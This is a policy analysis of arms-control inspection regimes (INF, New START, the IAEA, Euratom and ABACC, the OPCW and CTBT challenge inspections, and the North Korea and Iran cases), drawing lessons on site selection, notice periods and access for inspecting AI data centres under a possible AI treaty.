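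Inspection quotas were based on the number of units rather than bases, so a state could not reduce its quota by moving three regiments onto one base. Data centres would raise the same problem, because one campus may hold several large clusters that different companies use. A treaty that counted campuses would give operators a reason to build fewer, larger ones.

A passive quota also limits the total number of visits that all the states on the other side can make. If a dozen NATO members had planned separately, several might have picked the same tank regiment near their borders while nobody inspected the units further east. NATO therefore set up a Verification Coordinating Committee in 1990. Members brought their plans to it, agreed who would inspect whom and when, and shared the reports afterwards. They also took each other's experts on inspections. A heading in the *Provisions of the Protocol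 on Inspection* (1992), the version in British law, confirms that the treaty allowed this.

Two further rules prevented a single country, or the inspected state's own allies, from taking over the quota. No country could make more than half of the declared-site inspections that another had to accept each year, and no country could make more than five inspections a year within its own alliance. Without the second rule, a state with something to hide might have asked an ally to use up its quota by inspecting harmless barracks.

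A state could not refuse inspectors a visit to a declared site, and could delay one only in an emergency beyond its control. Inspectors could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The state could refuse, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons covered by the treaty. Under the same rules for AI, inspectors could search for a large undeclared data centre, the worst case, only if the state that had hidden it agreed.

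### How the inspections stopped

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years and ran out in 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile, it could no longer carry out inspections under the treaty. Inspections limited to the old list of sites might well have missed the missile even if they had continued. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

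New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after the United States and Russia had carried out 328 of them. When Washington wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, stretching a clause meant for unusual circumstances. It complained that sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States, which Washington denied. An earlier version of the clause, in START I, let a state exempt some air bases "in infrequent special cases" if it explained why.

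In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but said Russia would keep to its limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe the limits for one more year but did not mention inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had left the European treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

No outside body could overrule any of these decisions. The United States could object to the exemption and later withhold its own data, but it could not order Russia to open a base. A bilateral right to choose sites works only as long as both governments cooperate, and a government that expects to be caught breaking the agreement has a reason to stop cooperating.

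### Company data centres and third countries

Missile bases belong to the government that signed the treaty, so when Moscow told a base commander to freeze his launchers, he obeyed. An AI company can go to court, and in the United States it could insist on a warrant. A few private plants did come under the nuclear treaties. From 1988, Soviet inspectors lived beside a factory in Magna, Utah, owned by the rocket maker Hercules. But Hercules built missiles for the US government and had a strong reason not to offend it. An AI company with mostly private customers would have less reason to cooperate, so the government would need a law requiring the company to do so.

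Companies also lose money when inspectors arrive. A freeze on a data centre could interrupt services for thousands of customers unconnected to the suspected training run, whereas a freeze on a missile base may disturb an exercise. The bilateral treaties contain no rule on who pays for such losses, and a rival that could cause them 18 times a year might value them more than the information it gained.

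The choice is more complicated when more countries are involved. The INF Treaty had only two parties at first, but many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there needed the host countries' consent. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom consented in a single agreement, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1988), so Soviet teams did not have to ask before each visit. After the Soviet Union broke up, six successor states had sites open to inspection. Four of them took an active part, according to Atomic Archive, and the other two left most of the work to them.

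Malaysia could give the same kind of advance consent for data centres on its territory, but it would be less clear whose sites they were. The American missiles in Britain belonged to the United States, and American officials escorted the Soviet inspectors. A data centre in Malaysia may have a local owner, American chips and a Chinese customer, so the treaty would have to say which government must admit the inspectors and whose quota the visit counts against.

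Two rivals can also restrain each other in a way that a larger group cannot. If Washington had used its New START visits to harass Russian bases, Moscow could have done the same in return. A country that hosts data centres but has no AI laboratories abroad could not retaliate in this way. If ten states each received 18 visits to American sites, American companies would face 180 a year. A passive quota would lower the total, but somebody would then have to divide the visits among ten governments that, unlike the members of NATO, may not trust each other with the choice.

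## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency choose sites, and where does it need consent?

The treaties between rivals let each government choose the sites it inspects, which becomes awkward when ten governments want to visit the same country. An international organisation can avoid this by leaving the choice to its own staff. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium into bombs. Those that join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept the agency's inspections.

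The Agency's permanent staff, the secretariat, work under a Director General and answer to a 35-state Board of Governors. The secretariat can choose freely which of a state's declared plants to inspect, but it may need the state's agreement to inspect a place the state has not declared.

| Type of visit | Who decides | Warning | How the state can lawfully hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Secretariat | One week, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants | By claiming "unusual circumstances", which the Director General reports to the Board |
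| Unannounced routine inspection | Secretariat, by random sampling | Only a forecast of the general period | As above |
| Complementary access, under the Additional Protocol | Secretariat | 24 hours, or two hours during another visit to the same site | By offering a substitute, at some types of location |
| Special inspection | Director General, with the Board's support if the state objects | Depends on talks with the state | By withholding agreement until the Board demands access |

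A state can also simply lock the gate. That breaks its agreement, but the Agency has no means of opening it.

### Routine inspections

The Agency bases its agreements with individual states on a model text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. A state reports its nuclear material and describes each plant. The state and the Agency then agree on "strategic points" inside the plant, such as the places where workers weigh uranium, and inspectors on routine visits may see only those points and the plant's records. The state has a say in which rooms the inspectors enter, but the Agency's secretariat picks the plant and the date.

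The model also limits the total inspection effort in a state, by adding up a yearly allowance for each facility. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the allowance is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a weight adjusted for how useful the material would be in a weapon. A plant with 400 effective kilograms adds 600 person-days to the state's ceiling, and one with 1,600 adds 1,200. Such a plant adds at least 450 person-days, while a reactor adds 50.

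An AI treaty could tie inspection effort to compute in the same way. However, the square-root formula would favour large sites, much as counting campuses would. A state that merged two plants of 400 effective kilograms each would reduce their combined inspection allowance from 1,200 person-days to about 850.

The secretariat can also concentrate its effort on one plant. A state that thinks this is excessive has a right to consultation but cannot veto it.

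How often inspectors come depends on how fast a state could cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the Agency aims to notice missing material before a state could build a weapon with it. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. For these plants, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the goal as detecting 25 kilograms of the isotope in highly enriched uranium within one month, or 75 kilograms in less enriched uranium within a year. Critics say modern centrifuges work too fast for such goals. An AI treaty could face the same problem, because faster chips shorten the time an operator needs to train a forbidden model.

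The Agency normally gives notice before it inspects, but paragraph 84 of the model agreement lets it make "a portion" of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". It doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing or ask the Board first.

States get some warning of the Agency's unannounced inspections. Where practicable, the Agency has to tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect, and it must take account of the plant's operating plans. This does little harm at a uranium plant, but a data centre operator who knew that inspectors might come in March or April could schedule a five-week training run for May. Such notice would be safe for data centres only if it left no gaps between the periods.

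Applying for a visa before each trip would give the host state weeks of warning. States must therefore give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to IAEA guidance for governments. The host state's officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them, so inspectors need not wait for an escort.

Unlike the bilateral missile treaties, the model agreement also has rules on costs. The Agency pays for extraordinary expenses caused by its specific requests only if it agreed to beforehand. A cloud provider that had to interrupt its customers' work would want stronger protection.

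### Places outside the routine

Routine inspections cover what a state has declared. According to an IAEA overview, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and then a dispute with North Korea persuaded governments that this was not enough. In May 1997 the Board approved a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places.

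If a state has the Additional Protocol in force, inspectors who are already checking a fuel plant can ask to see another building on the site, such as a locked workshop, at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. For a visit unconnected with another inspection, they must give 24 hours' notice. The secretariat makes the request by itself, in writing and with reasons. Access takes place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.

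The Protocol's rule on managed access would have helped in the invented case where a company closed Hall 3 to protect a customer's trade secrets. The company could have covered screens or chosen a route through the building, but it could not have used secrecy to stop the inspectors from learning what they came to learn.

The Agency may not use complementary access "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot routinely visit every location on a state's list. If it wants access because of a question about the state's declarations, it must let the state answer before it asks for entry, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.

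A state has more discretion over access to places farther from the declared site. The Agency may name any location in the country for environmental sampling, the collection of dust or soil that might contain traces of nuclear material. But a state that is "unable" to admit the inspectors there can offer neighbouring places or other means instead. This substitution would be close to useless for an undeclared data centre, because inspectors could learn nothing about what the chips computed from soil in the next field.

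Each state also decides whether to accept the Protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and Brazil and Argentina have not signed it.

American law adds a delay, much as it does for chemical inspections. BIS asks a private site for consent and seeks an administrative warrant if the site does not agree within four hours. The two hours' notice in the IAEA's rules can therefore become most of a day at a private site in the United States.

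### The centrifuge halls

Enrichment plants resemble AI data centres more closely than missile bases do, because the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes, and engineers pipe many centrifuges together into a "cascade". Cascades in their usual arrangement produce material for reactor fuel, but staff can make bomb material by rearranging the pipes or feeding the product through again.

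The owners of centrifuge enrichment plants did not want inspectors in the cascade halls, where they might learn how to build centrifuges. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American government laboratory, a former Agency official recalls that the operator at Almelo in the Netherlands refused when inspectors first tried to enter the halls. Inspectors could count the uranium going in and coming out, but without entering the halls they could not give assurance that nobody was enriching it further than declared.

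In November 1980, six countries with the technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to settle the matter.

In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, procedures and purposes to ten candidates for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. One of the procedures they examined would keep the inspector out of the cascade hall while the plant's own staff carried the Agency's sealed radiation detectors through it. Because she would see no secrets, she would need to give hardly any notice. But she would have to know where each detector had been and whether the staff had used it properly, and the team doubted that this was practicable.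 The same difficulty arises when a data centre operator offers to run the inspectors' software on its own machines.

Menzel (1984) reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas. Inspectors arrive at the plant, and the operator has to let them into the cascade hall within two hours. They make about four to twelve of these visits a year, depending on the size of the plant. They look for pipes, valves or feeding equipment that do not match the declared design, and can take measurements to check for highly enriched uranium.

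Two hours gives staff time to cover sensitive parts, but not to dismantle a hidden production line. The limit on frequency keeps inspectors from studying the machines at length. Both sides could accept the arrangement because the two-hour rule was based on how long concealment takes.

On 21 January 2023, inspectors making an unannounced visit of this sort to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, found that the staff had connected two cascades in a way that differed substantially from what Iran had declared. Nobody could have disconnected them in the time it took the inspectors to walk down the tunnel. An engineer at a data centre could stop a computing job in that time, so the two-hour rule cannot simply be applied to data centres. Because computing can be concealed within seconds, the same reasoning again supports using logs that are copied continuously.

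The agreement took longer because Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business jointly. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that governments and inspectorates had already argued over access for more than a decade before the project began. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the Almelo plant. Walker thinks the joint business was worth the trouble because it also helped prevent the spread of weapons. Still, a data centre in Malaysia with American chips and Chinese customers could well lead to a similar dispute before the first inspector arrived.

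### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The country declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples, including dust from the equipment, at the plant in Yongbyon where North Korea had separated plutonium. Plutonium gradually decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had done this several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium it presented to inspectors also didn't match the waste presented with it. Either North Korea's explanation was wrong or it had made more plutonium than it admitted.

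Testing the rest of the waste could have settled the question. The United States gave the Agency satellite photographs of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. Both sites looked like waste stores, and somebody had apparently tried to disguise them. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both.

Under the model agreement, the Agency can make a special inspection when it considers the information it has inadequate. It has to consult the state first, and it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the matter can go to the Board or to arbitration. Arbitration is slow, since each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator and the two arbitrators have another 30 to find a third. If the case is "essential and urgent", the Board can call on the state to act without waiting for the outcome.

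North Korea refused Blix's request. It said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and objected to the use of photographs from a hostile power. Blix showed the photographs to the Board. On 25 February, the Board backed him and gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors.

On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but the inspectors still had no access to the two sites.

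The United States then negotiated over the inspection along with several other issues. Under an agreement of October 1994, North Korea froze its plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors, and inspectors would see the waste sites only after much of the reactor construction was complete. The inspection never took place. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* records that North Korea expelled the last two inspectors in December 2002.

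The Agency handled the choice of site about as well as it could have. It had its own evidence from the samples, a state supplied the location, the Director General asked to inspect, and the Board agreed. But the right to inspect only allowed the Agency to find North Korea in breach when it refused. This had some value because it turned a laboratory's doubts into a public finding that the Security Council had to discuss, though it did not give inspectors access to the waste.

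The delay matters too. The Board's deadline fell 44 days after Blix's request, longer than the five-week training run in the invented case.

The Agency has seldom used special inspections. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the Agency asked Syria for further access for years without requesting a special inspection. A Director General who expects a refusal has to consider whether the public breach will help or make inspectors lose the access they still have.

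### Rejecting the inspectors

States can also weaken a visit they cannot lawfully refuse by objecting to inspectors. The Director General must propose each inspector to the state by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. It can also withdraw its acceptance later. The IAEA model does not require the state to give a reason. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that does not reply within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector, so it cannot block one simply by not answering.

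If a state keeps refusing proposed inspectors and this impedes inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The IAEA's early rules for inspectors already included this remedy, and it has never become a power to impose a particular inspector on a state.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised it at a meeting of the Agency's Board. According to Director General Rafael Grossi, they made up about a third of the Agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. They included experts in enrichment, the part of Iran's programme that most worried the Board. Grossi acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the Agency formally permitted the withdrawal, but called the withdrawal disproportionate and unprecedented. More than a year later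 Iran offered to consider four new experienced inspectors.

Iran weakened inspections without closing any plants, by rejecting experienced inspectors. The Agency could still choose where and when to go, but it had fewer people who would recognise an unusual arrangement of pipes. State A rejected inspectors in the same way in the invented case. An AI treaty would do better to copy START I's short list of permitted objections to inspectors. Few people understand large training runs, and many of them have worked for one of the companies, which gives a government an easy excuse to object.

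### Iran and the 24-day clock

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to limit how long disputes over access could last. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. A Joint Commission of eight participants supervised the deal: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

If the Agency suspected nuclear work at an undeclared place, it first asked Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access in writing, and the clock started:

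- Iran and the Agency had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
- If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran had to do, by consensus or by the votes of at least five of the eight participants.
- Iran then had three days to do it.

No participant had a veto. The United States, the three European countries and the European Union could reach five votes without Russia, China or Iran. This was unusual, because Iran had agreed in advance that it could be outvoted on access to its own territory. The Agency still had to make the request, so the five could not send inspectors wherever they liked.

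Critics pointed out that 24 days was enough to empty a building. Supporters replied that uranium particles are extremely hard to remove, and a later case gave them some support. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Somebody had cleared it out before inspectors arrived in early 2019, but their samples still contained uranium particles. Computation leaves no such residue, so competent engineers with 24 days may be able to remove every trace of a forbidden run from a data centre's machines. Any remaining evidence would then have to come from records outside the operator's control.

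The participants appear never to have used the voting procedure, so nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed. A dispute in 2020 went through the ordinary procedure instead. In January the Agency asked to visit two undeclared places, and Iran refused. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and in late August, after Grossi had travelled to Tehran, Iran agreed. This took about seven months, although the Protocol sets a notice period of 24 hours. By then the United States had left the deal, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol.

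Access worsened sharply after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In November, inspectors were again working at some undamaged facilities (Qazinform, *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but not at the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

In September 2026 inspectors managed to visit only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a report on 13 November the Agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors. It could no longer confirm that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister said around the same time that inspectors would not see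 the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met.

One of the missing sites shows that a declaration may be of little use to inspectors. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The secretariat has the right to choose this plant for a routine inspection but cannot send inspectors to a plant it cannot locate. An AI treaty should therefore ask states for coordinates and floor plans when they declare a site, and have somebody check them early.

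Libnanews points out that the Agency's inability to verify the material does not prove that Iran diverted it. A state at war also has a better reason than usual to keep inspectors out, because they could be hurt and their findings could help an enemy choose targets. A government that regards its AI data centres as military assets might raise the same objection in a crisis, which is when its rivals would most want to know what was running there.

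### When two inspectorates share a site

In most of Europe, nuclear operators have to admit inspectors from both the Agency and Euratom, whose inspectors work for the European Commission. Under an agreement between the two bodies that took effect in 1977, Euratom draws up the general schedule of its inspections in cooperation with the Agency, and the Agency arranges to be present at some of them. The two have formed joint teams since 1992, according to a case study from ODI, a London think tank. The number of inspections in the EU has fallen since then, but ODI attributes this mainly to the closure of large nuclear plants, not to the partnership.

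Euratom can inspect on its own, and its founding treaty gives its inspectors access to places, records and people at all times. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and he has three days to decide. If that is too slow, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. Euratom can therefore use courts and national authorities to force entry to sites that the Agency could not enter. It has this power because EU countries have given their common institutions authority over companies on their territory, which neither the United States nor China is likely to do.

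The Agency normally relies on observing Euratom's work at these joint inspections, but it can carry out its own checks if the need is urgent and unforeseen and it could not otherwise achieve the inspections' purpose. It also keeps its right to make unannounced visits. The overlap is useful for site selection because an operator with a friend in one inspectorate would still have to worry about the other.

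Brazil and Argentina, which had each suspected the other of wanting a nuclear bomb, came to a similar arrangement. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors act for ABACC, not their governments, and its secretariat in Rio de Janeiro decides where they go. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement later that year, and it came into force in 1994.

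The IAEA and the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) coordinate their inspection dates, usually visit together and share some equipment. Each must reach its own conclusions, and each has its own right to inspect, so neither legally needs the other's permission. Going together makes surprise inspections harder to arrange, because ABACC's inspector for a Brazilian plant normally comes from Argentina and has to be nearby when the IAEA wants to inspect.

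A version for AI would send American engineers into Chinese data centres and Chinese engineers into American ones, on dates chosen by a joint office. Each side would have its own specialists on the spot but could not direct them to a particular laboratory. Brazil and Argentina began opening their nuclear plants to each other in the 1980s, several years before they let a joint body make that choice.

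## How do the chemical weapons and nuclear test treaties authorise a surprise visit?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the treaty's secretariat selects ordinary chemical plants for inspection at random. A member state that suspects a breach can also name any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and inspectors go there unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop them. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection requires the votes of at least 30 of the 51 council members.

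On paper, the chemical treaty goes further than the nuclear inspection agreements, which let a state delay a visit to an undeclared site by withholding its consent. But neither council has ever had to vote on an inspection, because no state has requested a challenge inspection of a chemical site and the test ban is not in force. Several countries that must ratify the ban before it takes effect, including the United States and China, have not done so.

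### Drawing chemical plants by lot

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the chemical inspections. Its draw covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, for products such as dyes and plastics, but might also be able to make weapons. Governments list every plant site that made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year, with its address, operator and main activities. They also list plants that made more than 30 tonnes of chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, but these plants enter the draw only above 200 tonnes.

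According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the secretariat must select plants at random, for example with specially designed software. A plant's chance of being selected can depend on the need for a fair geographical spread, what the secretariat knows about the plant, and proposals from member states.

A fair geographical spread can mean different things. Suppose one country has 400 plants and another has 20. If the software draws from all 420 plants, the second country gets about one visit in 21. If it first draws a country and then a plant, the second country gets about half the visits, and each of its plants is 20 times as likely to be chosen as a plant in the first country. Countries with few plants complained that the secretariat's early method gave them too many inspections, and the Director-General revised it from 2008 to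 give more weight to the plants themselves.

The annex also limits these inspections to two a year at any one plant site. The total a country must accept each year is capped at three plus 5% of the number of plant sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower.

| Declared plant sites | Most inspections a year | As a share of the sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
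| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The ceiling benefits the countries with the most plants. If an AI treaty copied it, the countries with the most data centres would face the lightest inspection relative to their size, and those are the countries that rivals would most want to check.

Members have argued longest over proposals from states. The annex required them to decide in 2000 how governments could propose plants, for instance through regional groups. They failed to agree, and the secretariat has apparently used only the other two factors since. Proposals could draw on intelligence that governments have and the secretariat lacks, but they could also let a government steer inspectors towards a competitor's factories without the justification that a challenge inspection requires.

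Still, letting proposals raise a site's chance in a random draw has some appeal for AI data centres, because a state could act on a suspicion without making an accusation. In a single draw from a hundred equally weighted sites, each has a 1% chance of being picked. If a proposal multiplies one site's weight by five, its chance rises to 5 in 104, or nearly 5%. The host could not tell whether a visit resulted from the proposal or from luck. But if ten governments proposed the same AI laboratory, and each proposal counted for five, its chance would rise to about a third (50 in 149), so the treaty would have to limit how far proposals could add up.

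The draw keeps the plant's government from steering inspectors to a harmless site, but the visit is not a surprise, because the secretariat must give at least 120 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant. The visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors see records only if the host agrees that this would help. These terms suit a search for forbidden chemicals, which can leave traces in pipes and drains. At a data centre, records are most of the evidence, so the same terms would leave inspectors with little to examine.

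### Naming a suspect

Suppose state B believes that state A is making nerve agent in a warehouse. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), B sends a request to the executive council and the Director-General at the same time. B must say which rule A may be breaking and give the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps B correct it if it is not, but does not have to decide whether B is right.

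The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Its deliberations must not delay the inspectors. Meanwhile, the Director-General picks the team and sends the request to A at least 12 hours before the team lands.

The landing does not put the inspectors inside the warehouse. Part X of the Verification Annex lets A dispute the boundary, or perimeter, that B has drawn around the site. If A receives the minimum notice and then uses all the time it has, the visit to an undeclared site runs like this:

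- Hour 0: A receives the request.
- Hour 12: The team lands.
- Hour 24: A has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- Hour 48: The team reaches the edge of the site, or of a larger area that A has proposed instead.
- Hour 120: A has to let the team inside the original perimeter.

Inspectors on a challenge inspection can therefore wait five days to enter the site, as long as the notice for a routine inspection. But they spend about three of those days at the perimeter, where they can watch the exits and search departing vehicles other than private cars. A state could hardly drive out a production line or a surplus of AI chips unnoticed, but inspectors at the perimeter would not see an engineer stop a training run.

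Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access. A may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and ask the team to choose a limited number of rooms at random. Logging off computers hardly hinders a chemical inspection, but it would ruin an inspection of a data centre, so draft AI agreements that copy the challenge inspection should leave that provision out. In the United States, officials might also need a criminal search warrant before anyone entered.

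The requesting state can ask to send an observer. The inspected state should normally accept, and if it refuses, the inspection team records the refusal in its report. The council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the requesting state did abuse that right, the council can consider making it pay some of the costs.

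### Who has to find the votes?

To block the inspection, A needs the votes of at least three-quarters of the chemical treaty's 41-member council, which is 31 votes. The treaty requires three-quarters of "all its members", which on a plain reading includes A and B even though neither may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, A has half a day to win over 31 of the other 39 members. B needs only nine of them to vote against blocking, abstain or stay away. Western states hold ten seats, so if B is one of them and A is not, B's nine Western partners can save the inspection by withholding their votes.

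Under the test ban treaty, B must win approval to inspect A. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires "at least 30 affirmative votes" from the treaty's council within 96 hours. A and B may join the debate but not vote, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. If both sit on the council, B has to persuade 30 of the other 49 members, so the request fails if 20 of them abstain.

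| | Chemical weapons treaty | Test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41, to stop the visit | 30 of 51, to allow it |
| Who has to find them | The accused state | The accusing state |
| Whom an abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |
| Abstentions that settle the matter, if both states are on the council | 9 of 39 | 20 of 49 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |

Suppose a third of the eligible members support B's request for an inspection, a third support A in opposing it, and the rest abstain. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspection goes ahead, because A has only 13 of the 31 votes needed to block it. Under the test ban treaty, B has only 16 or 17 of the 30 votes needed to approve the inspection, so it does not happen. If the United States accused China of an unlicensed training run, or China accused the United States, many governments would prefer not to offend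 either, so the treatment of abstentions could well decide whether inspectors go. In a treaty with only these two members, neither rule would work, because there would be no other members to vote.

*A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks by the British research group ACRONYM, describes the dispute between the United States and China that led to the test ban's rule. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to block them, which negotiators called a "red light", because evidence could disappear while diplomats argued. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel worried more about harassment and spying, so they wanted each inspection to need a "green light", meaning approval by two-thirds or three-quarters of the council.

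In May 1996 the chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed that a simple majority, or 26 votes, be enough to approve an inspection. The United States said it could accept this. China objected that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, for which the treaty elsewhere required a two-thirds majority, and in August it made clear that it would not sign without a higher threshold. In 1963 the failure to close a gap of four visits had helped prevent a complete test ban, but this time the United States conceded four votes and accepted a threshold of 30.

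France, and later Australia, had earlier proposed a voting rule that depended on the source of the evidence, which might have suited both sides better. If the treaty's own monitoring stations had recorded a suspicious event, inspectors would go unless the council voted to stop them. If the accusation rested only on a state's own satellites or spies, two-thirds of the council would first have to approve. This addressed China's complaint that only a few countries have such tools and might use them selectively. The final treaty accepts both kinds of evidence and requires the same vote for each.

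An AI treaty could revive the distinction. Readings from a power meter that both sides helped install might trigger a visit unless a large majority voted to block it, while a visit based on a rival's account of what a whistleblower said might need approval first.

The test ban treaty's inspection process would be too slow for a data centre. Inspectors who arrive days after an underground explosion can still look for radioactive gases and aftershocks, but a training run leaves no such traces. The Director-General tells the accused state about the request within six hours, and that state then has up to 72 hours to explain itself. If the council approves the inspection, the state gets at least another 24 hours' notice before the team arrives. ACRONYM puts the whole process at up to a week.

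Once an inspection has started, the test ban switches to a blocking vote. The inspectors report progress within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. The treaty also punishes abuse more heavily than the chemical weapons treaty does. A state that makes a frivolous request may have to pay the costs, and may temporarily lose its right to make further requests or to sit on the council. These penalties could reassure an AI company that fears harassment, but they might also discourage honest accusations.

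### Why has nobody asked?

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's separate procedure for chemical attacks. There is no public sign of either request since then. The risk of a blocking vote is very unlikely to be the reason, because such a vote is so hard to win.

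In April 2025 the US government announced that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its civil war, and that it would impose sanctions on Sudan. The Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that Sudan denied the allegation and complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch called for an OPCW investigation, including by challenge inspection, according to MyJoyOnline.

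In July 2026 the State Department said that Sudan's own committee of inquiry was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection (Sudan Tribune, 2026). The United States could have demanded one that same day. By September several countries had formally requested only clarification, the OPCW told The National (2026). The OPCW's then Director-General had told its council that only member states could act on credible allegations and that the secretariat could not start an investigation (OPCW, 2025).

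*Fear of finding nothing* fits this case best. A request has to contain the information behind it, and the United States may not want to reveal its sources. On 24 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, said the secretariat still had not received detailed enough information, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). She invited states to send evidence confidentially. Chlorine, the suspected weapon, is also used to purify drinking water, so finding a store of it would prove little. Two years after an attack, the gas is long gone.

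An inconclusive report would help the accused state. Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, already presents Dallafior's complaint as showing that the accusations lack proof (*Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays*, 2026). A state that suspected an illegal training run would face the same risk.

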